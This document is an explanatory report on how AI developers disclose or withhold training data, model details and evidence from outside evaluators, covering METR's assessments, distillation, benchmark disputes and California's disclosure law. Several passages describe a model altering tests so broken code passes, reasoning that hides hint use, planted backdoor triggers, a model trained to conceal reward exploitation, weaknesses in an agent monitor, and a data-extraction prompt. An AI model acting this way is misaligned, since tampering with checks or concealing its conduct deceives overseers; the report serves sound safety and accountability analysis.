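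Wan and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a business building a product on someone else's model wants to know about the training data and the tests because it takes on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its models partly on this basis. Most people who use a chatbot never ask about either. This fits the economic argument that a firm will disclose more when the people it depends on care about the answer. But one company that declined to take part said that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

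The last row of the table shows that platform owners disclosed less about risks in both comparisons. In the smaller one, the gap is entirely due to Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored 60% each, while the other three companies averaged 7%. Both of these companies have put safety at the centre of their public image, so their scores may have little to do with their lack of a social network or a shopping site.

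Alibaba and DeepSeek make a closer comparison. Both are Chinese companies that release their models' weights, and neither wrote its own report for the index. Alibaba owns huge online marketplaces, while DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund. They received the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators and had identical percentages for data acquisition, data properties and model information. DeepSeek scored six points higher overall. If Alibaba's marketplaces affect what it discloses about its data, the effect is too small to show in these scores.

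Thirteen companies are too few to settle the question. Randomly dividing them into groups of five and eight would produce average scores at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The grouping also depends on judgement. OpenAI could reasonably belong with the platform owners because it has a huge store of conversations with ChatGPT users, although moving it would change the averages very little.

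Several other differences between the companies could hide an effect or create a false one:

- Customers matter, as the comparison without business sellers shows. The scoring rules may also help companies that sell to businesses, because a company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it.
- Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for those that did not. About half of each group wrote their own, so this probably doesn't explain the gap between platform owners and the rest.
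- Size seems less important. Using the final scores, the six established technology companies average 41 and the seven start-ups 40.
- Copyright lawsuits give many developers a reason to keep quiet about their sources, whether or not they own a platform.

Some of the most relevant companies are missing from the index. Microsoft and Baidu, which both own search engines, declined to take part. If companies with valuable data are more likely to decline, the index will make platform owners look more open than they are.

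Google's decision not to train its basic Gemini models on search records suggests that owning a platform doesn't necessarily give a company a data advantage in AI. A better study would measure how much each model gained from exclusive data, but companies disclose too little about their data for outsiders to do this.

### Open weights without the training data

Open-weight models are now common, and many businesses use them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The Initiative maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but this finding is unflattering to its own side.

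Releasing weights gives outsiders white-box access, so they can do a lot of safety research without the developer's permission and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Researchers who study a closed model may find that the company has changed it in the meantime. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on how well they disclose such changes and let others verify them. The developers earned 44% of the available points on average, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest. Companies that run open-weight models for others also don't fully disclose changes such as quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to make it cheaper to run.

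Open weights are much less useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, researchers can measure how often and may find the associated internal activity, but they can't look up which documents it learned the advice from. They also can't reliably rule out contamination or poisoning. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in the models they tested, regardless of size. With only the weights, an outside researcher would have to guess the trigger, whereas access to the dataset would at least let them search for suspicious documents.

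A few projects release the data as well. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data for its OLMo models. In 2025 it released a tool that takes a model's answer and finds passages in the training data that match it word for word. Researchers can use it to see whether a model has copied a claim or put it together from other material. Outsiders can do this for any model whose training data are public, which excludes Llama and DeepSeek's models.

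Swiss AI, a public research initiative, released the weights, data and training code for its Apertus models. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, scored 39 models on documentation criteria drawn from the EU's AI Act. The larger Apertus model came first, with 38 points out of 42, and the smaller one came second. The best-documented open-weight models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tied for third with 31.

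OpenAI publishes almost nothing about the size or architecture of its flagship models, but it documents an open-weight model far more fully. It has the same ChatGPT user conversations whichever model it releases, so a model's commercial importance seems to affect OpenAI's openness more than the company's exclusive data does.

The fully open projects come mostly from universities and non-profits, which have no lead over rivals to protect and may exist partly to share research. These projects show that a developer can train a useful model and publish its data, but not that a company could do so without losing business. IBM is the closest commercial example. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM is the only company in the index that lets outsiders such as auditors examine its training data and describes the data well enough for others to recreate them.

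IBM probably has less to lose from disclosure than the leading developers do, because a competitor gains less from copying a model like IBM's than from copying one of the most capable. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model, which is small by industry standards, cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But Mistral and Midjourney were not clearly ahead of everyone else either, and they earned no points for disclosing what went into their models, so IBM's openness was also a choice about what to sell.

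Some groups keep data exclusive for reasons unrelated to competition. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori and uses a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. Releasing everything would be more transparent but would betray the speakers' trust.

### How leading developers stopped publishing

OpenAI used to publish much more about its models. In 2020 it disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the proportions of its main training datasets. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without details of its size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training methods or dataset. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons.

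According to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company's first concern had been to stay ahead of competitors. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," and thought AI would eventually become so powerful that releasing it openly would be unwise.

Some critics replied, in a Verge article reproduced on downes.ca, that secrecy made it harder to develop safeguards against the dangers of systems like GPT-4. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training set. The two sides had different risks in mind. Publishing a training method could help a reckless developer build a dangerous model, while withholding the data makes it harder for researchers to find flaws in an existing one.

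OpenAI also said in 2023 that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on what to publish. A company worried only about competitors could safely make such an offer, but OpenAI would still choose the advisers and decide whether to follow their advice.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, later made a similar change. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the changes made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

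Delaying a paper on a new technique by six months protects know-how, which loses value quickly as others make the same discovery. A paper about a product's weaknesses may teach competitors very little, but it could embarrass the company, and it is the kind of paper safety researchers most need. If the report is accurate, the same review process can serve to protect know-how or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason delayed a particular paper.

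Google has some of the most valuable exclusive data in the world, yet DeepMind's restrictions apply to techniques. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a company rich in data will share its methods. One possible reason for the restrictions is that competitors had benefited so much from Google's paper on the transformer.

Secrecy can make it harder to hire researchers, who often want to publish. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, found that in spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki suggests that DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed. They are unlikely to be the main cause, because those who left most often went to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, none of which is known for unrestricted publishing. Staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned pay,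 low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public.

Employees who leave a company can take know-how with them, but not billions of records. Secrecy may therefore hurt a company that depends on know-how if it drives researchers to competitors. A company that depends on data has less to lose when staff leave, so it can restrict what they publish with less risk.

According to the United Nations University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as parameter counts, dataset sizes and training time for several of their largest models. These companies still publish long system cards about their safety tests.

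The companies' leaders nevertheless talk about openness. In autumn 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted the company to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the public "deserves to know what is going on". Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that companies start by publishing the amount of computing power used to train each model. They already know this figure and could release it immediately. They could object with Google's argument about combining facts, but that argument is weaker for a single rough number when the architecture and data remain secret.

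### Why companies guard their models' outputs

A company that keeps its data and design secret still gives away some of their value through its model's answers. In distillation, a competitor sends the model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The competitor never sees the original training data, but its model picks up some of what the first one learned from them. Because the answers can be used as training data, the first model's owner has reason to protect them too.

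In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for 3.4 million, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Both focused largely on programming and software tool use. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, and targeted Claude's reasoning.

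Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a normal way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objected that competitors had broken its terms and evaded its regional restrictions. The evidence comes from records of Claude use that only Anthropic holds, so outsiders have little chance of checking the figures.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is especially useful for distillation because a competitor can use it to train a model in how to reach answers, as well as in the answers themselves. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning text and answers from one of Google's models, and it became much better at competition mathematics. A company may therefore worry about competitors obtaining even a small number of examples.

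When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it thought this would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, without training to make them presentable. It didn't want to show users the unpolished result. DeepSeek's R1 model, released a few months later, showed its reasoning in full and had a licence that allowed distillation.

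Hiding a model's full reasoning makes some safety research much harder. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead alter the test so that the broken program passes. A researcher who sees only the final result may think the repair worked. The full reasoning might include the plan to alter the test, but a summary could leave it out without the researcher knowing. Researchers can study reasoning in open-weight models instead, though their findings may not apply to a closed model with different training.

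Reasoning text is imperfect evidence, so outsiders lose less than it first appears when they can't read it in full. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A researcher who finds no sign of cheating in the text therefore can't conclude that the model didn't cheat. But the researchers needed the full text to discover this, and outsiders need it to find out whether newer models' reasoning is more reliable.

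Measures against distillation can also affect researchers who don't need the reasoning text. A safety researcher may send a model tens of thousands of similar prompts from several accounts, and a company looking for distillers could easily mistake this for an attack. One solution is to approve researchers in advance and give them free or special access. In the 2025 index, only Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how they give outside researchers free credits to use their models. Only Amazon and IBM said whether they offered more specialised access and roughly how many people had it.

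Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also gives the companies that practise it a reason for secrecy. A developer that had used a competitor's outputs without permission would reveal this by describing its training data accurately, so it might prefer to say nothing even if it had no valuable data of its own. Seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed whether their flagship model was derived from another model.

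## Do AI companies with secrets let outside evaluators in?

Some developers hide their models' full reasoning from the public but have shown it to an outside evaluator. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents working inside these companies could escape human control. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

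METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR and the companies divided control over what was published. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but had no right to approve. The pilot gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to get a company's approval.

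The companies could still redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. Each company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers could not tell from the published report if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing a damaging draft. Readers therefore can't assume that the four participants are typical of the industry, or that a company missing from the list has something to hide.

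METR says it allowed silent exits and contested relatively few redactions because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weakly supported criticism is ordinary editorial caution. But a company that can end an evaluator's access can influence the evaluator without asking for anything. Comparing redactions by company would also have provided some of the best evidence on whether firms with exclusive data are more secretive.

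The four companies hold very different data. Google and Meta, for example, own large consumer platforms, unlike Anthropic. All four took part, so a data advantage evidently doesn't stop a company from admitting evaluators. But METR's description of what they supplied doesn't mention training data, so Google and Meta could let METR test their models without exposing their most valuable records. A request to search the training data would have been a much harder test of their willingness to let evaluators in.

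### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, went deeper into one company, studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

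Anthropic showed METR figures on the main stages of training and the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

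Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions instead. This is close to the confidential audit in the economists' models.

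METR's team concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The most important published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

| How METR estimated the pace | Multiple of the earlier pace |
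|---|---|
| Overall judgment, using public and private evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index with other reasonable methods of analysis | From 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic's index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. METR considered the 80% figure substantially uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause of the acceleration.

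### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the case for them on trust.

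The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can examine METR's analysis of the benchmark index. But Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they can't examine METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, but says it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its research. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends heavily on those bottlenecks.

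METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the items METR could not discuss as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks are both research know-how, and the details of bottlenecks could help a rival decide where to concentrate its effort. "Key intermediate measures" is harder to classify, because a measurement taken during training might reveal something about a model's architecture as well as the training method. None of the items appears to be a training dataset or a description of one.

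In this case, Anthropic seems to have been protecting mostly know-how, and the result was about as restrictive as anything a company might do to protect exclusive data. We can't tell from this how Anthropic would treat questions about its data, because METR was studying the pace of research and most of what it found was bound to be know-how.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is also ambiguous, since concern for either profit or safety alone could have led it to remove the same passages. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. Helping competitors go faster would threaten Anthropic's lead and also undermine the aim of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called on companies to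 slow down.

METR's access was useful despite the redactions. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the confidential version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

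Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly double the earlier pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Without access to the private version of the risk report, METR could not have told the public how close the August estimate was to double the earlier pace.

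METR criticised Anthropic even though it needed access from the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

The amount of redaction is a poor measure of secrecy, because a company could avoid redactions altogether by showing its evaluators nothing confidential. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. According to Lucas Sato of METR, they did not affect the conclusions. METR learned much more about Anthropic's inner workings in 2026, so much more had to be removed.

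Apart from redactions, Anthropic also limited the assessment by dropping, partway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about the split. The figures might have helped competitors, or they might have embarrassed a company that presents itself as unusually careful. Bot Mutiny notes two further pressures that METR disclosed. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also recognised that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

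### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the business, innovation, science and trade committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Faisal (2026) writes in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction.

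Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White did not use the term "trade secret", though the argument is much the same, and did not address the redactions individually. In the letter, White accepted that withholding the evidence makes METR's work hard to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

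Byrne replied within hours, asking for a copy on a confidential basis by 11 December. In this second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that had to judge the risks to the public. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

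Byrne's argument is strong because Anthropic's stated reason applies mainly to publication. Rivals gain nothing from a document that a committee reads and keeps secret. METR's staff had already seen the same evidence under a confidential arrangement, so Anthropic clearly doesn't consider every outsider too great a risk.

A committee of politicians may still pose a greater risk than an evaluator. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Parliamentary privilege protects committees from lawsuits over what they publish, so Anthropic could not rely on a confidentiality agreement as it can with METR. White's letter did not raise this point. Anthropic's answer to the confidential request will be more informative than its first refusal, because the company could offer a compromise, such as letting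 members read the document under supervision without keeping a copy.

Anthropic also distinguishes between evaluators, which a company can do while sincerely supporting outside scrutiny. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. That same month, it promised stronger independent assessment of its models. White's letter says the company values its continuing work with the UK's AI Security Institute.

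### OpenAI's evaluators and its own staff

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's promise of employee-level access for evaluators by promising the same. This resembles what economists call unravelling, in which one firm's openness makes it more awkward for the next to stay silent. Both companies had also signed up to a White House accord, so competition for a good reputation was not the only pressure on them.

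OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention that promise.

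OpenAI had already allowed some demanding tests. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

A dispute over contact with METR became public between Altman's pledge and the new agreements. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

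The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to tell them, and a company can enforce such a rule too harshly or for a bad reason. Neither side has said publicly what information was involved, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was protecting data, model design or know-how. The case does show a weakness in evaluations that rely on interviews. Evaluators may not know which documents to ask for unless staff mention them, and staff will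 say less if they think they could lose their jobs over a conversation. The dispute did not end OpenAI's relationship with METR, as the two reached an agreement a month later.

### What tests can miss without the training data

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access to models, internal figures and time with staff. None of these replaces access to the training data when a problem began there.

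Contamination is the simplest example. Suppose a safety test consists of dangerous requests, and half of them were in the model's training data along with the correct refusals. If the model refuses every familiar request and 70% of unfamiliar ones, its score will be

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%.

The model complies with 15% of dangerous requests on the test, but with 30% in real use, where most requests are unfamiliar. An auditor with access to the training data could find the test questions that also appear there and leave them out.

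An auditor who can't see a model's training data can check whether it has memorised a public test by writing new, similar questions. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, writing about 1,200 problems that closely resembled a popular public test and comparing models' scores on the two sets. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the most capable models showed little sign of having memorised the public ones. Models that were better at reproducing the public questions tended to have larger gaps between their two scores. The method works without the company's help, but it is expensive and requires two equally difficult sets of questions.

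Memorised personal data are harder to detect from outside, because if a model produces a name and a telephone number, a tester can't tell from the answer alone whether it memorised them or made them up. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a way round this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it often produced other text instead, some of it from its training data. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, including people's contact details.

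Nasr and colleagues did not have OpenAI's training data, so they searched for the passages in a huge collection of public web text they had assembled. A long exact match was good evidence of memorisation. But they could confirm only passages that were also in their collection, so their count was probably too low. This method is least useful for testing the models of a company with a data advantage, because if a model memorised a private medical record or a licensed archive, outsiders would have no public copy to check against.

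ChatGPT's safety training taught it to behave like an assistant but did not remove the training data it had memorised. Ordinary conversation gave little sign of this, so an auditor who asked only normal questions might reasonably have concluded that the model almost never revealed training data.

Planted examples present a similar difficulty, because whoever plants them wants the model to behave normally until it sees a trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. Testers can search more intelligently than that, but passing a large number of ordinary tests is still weak evidence that a model has no unknown trigger.

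An auditor with access to the training data could search it for malicious documents, but finding them would still be hard. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens might contain 10 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each. If an attacker planted 250 malicious documents, about the number that worked in the experiment by Anthropic and its British partners, they would make up one document in 40 million. The auditor would need good search tools and some idea of what to look for.

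*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how much access to a model helps auditors. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The experiment can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights, because no team had one without the other, but some of the successful teams found important clues by searching the data.

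Outside evaluators can miss a problem even when they have the complete dataset. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also developed a preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned birds. The effect appeared when both models started from the same underlying model. An auditor reading the numbers would have found nothing suspicious, and would have needed to know which model produced them. For synthetic data, a record of where the examples came from may be as important as the examples themselves.

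### When the test questions are the secret

New questions protect a test only while they stay secret, and a company that can see them has an advantage over rivals that can't.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, became the subject of a dispute over outside evaluation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, commissioned the problems from mathematicians and introduced the test in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the project. It later became clear that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to nearly all of them and their solutions.

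Some contributors said they had not known this. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the relationship earlier. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise, but an outsider would have difficulty finding any without seeing the training data.

A company can also benefit from a private test without training on it. It can compare several versions of a model, keep the one that does best, and study the problems the model gets wrong. A rival that sees only its own final score can't do the same. But OpenAI's money helped pay for a test that Epoch could use on everyone's models, and with less money, the project might have produced a worse test or none.

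Epoch's main safeguard was to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems. If OpenAI's model did much better on the other problems, this would suggest that it had learned from their solutions. But the check can detect only a large effect. If a model had a true success rate of 25% on both a group of 250 problems and a group of 50, its scores on the two groups could still differ by 13 percentage points by chance.

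The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This did not prove the earlier result false, because OpenAI had used an older set of problems and probably much more computing power, and had tested a different version of the model in December. But the gap shows why a company's score on a test it owns is more convincing if someone else can run the test on the model customers get.

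A related problem arose with data from human judges at Chatbot Arena, a website that began as an academic project at Berkeley. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that companies use in their marketing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the site gave a few large developers an unfair advantage. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could publish their best result and withhold the others.

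Random variation alone makes this practice misleading. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied that it used fresh votes to calculate a model's public score after release, which would remove most of this error. But if one variant wins because visitors like long, flattering answers, it will keep winning with fresh votes, even if it is no more accurate or safe than the others.

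Singh and colleagues were also concerned about who received the visitors' questions and votes. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In their experiment, training a model on a large share of Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judged the answers in that test, so the result might not apply to the website's human voters. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had a commercial interest in the dispute as well as direct experience of how the site worked.

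In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in LMArena's ranking. Meta had adapted that version for conversation and released a different one to the public, which ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests with other models, including the questions, answers and votes. Readers could see that voters had often preferred its long, cheerful answers, many full of emojis, to its rivals' shorter ones.

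## Can training data be kept from the public as a trade secret?

Outside testers who can't see a model's training data have to rely on what the developer tells them about it. California and the EU now require developers to publish a description of the data but let them keep the data itself secret. The law is unsettled on how much detail a government can demand before the description itself gives away a trade secret. Elon Musk's xAI has asked the courts to block California's law.

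### What California's law requires

California enacted the law, usually called AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is now section 3111 of the California Civil Code. A developer that offers Californians a generative AI system must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its website, covering 12 topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
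- how many data points they contain (a range will do), of what types, and how they serve the system's purpose
- whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent
- when the developer collected the data and first used them, how and why it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data

The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It exempts a few, such as those built for national defence and available only to federal bodies. Small companies and developers of open-weight models have to comply, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law has no exception for trade secrets, as Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*.

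None of the 12 topics is specifically about safety. Johnston complains in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the law requires developers to disclose unimportant details, such as the date they first used a dataset, but nothing about child abuse material, information on biological weapons, or overlap with test questions.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems together in five short paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the size of the data as trillions of tokens. OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably refers only to systems the law covers.

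Anthropic's summary is longer and covers the 12 topics one by one. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, found that neither company named a specific dataset. xAI also described its sources in broad groups.

| Summary | What a safety researcher can learn | What the researcher still needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | User conversations and synthetic data are among the sources, so a model could have memorised personal details or picked up habits from another model | The names of datasets, and of the models that produced the synthetic data |
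| Anthropic | It runs a web crawler and trains on human preferences and on safety and adversarial examples, so similar outside tests may flatter its models | The websites and suppliers, and how much came from each |
| xAI | Its sources include public internet data and third-party material | Nearly everything within those groups |

Johnston thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best of the three but finds several faults in it. Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston believes is too low by a factor of at least ten thousand. It refers readers to each model's system card for the dates of data collection, but Johnston did not find those dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. The summary also leaves out the pirated book collections that a copyright case revealed.

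An AI-text detector classified Anthropic's entire summary as AI-generated. If the detector is right, the summary may be vague partly because the company put little effort into it. Johnston found that when Claude was asked to write a vague summary for an imaginary AI company, it produced some phrases nearly identical to Anthropic's.

These summaries are almost no help to a researcher looking for contamination or planted documents. Someone who knows only that a company trains on web pages can't tell whether a particular test was on one of them.

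### xAI's three claims

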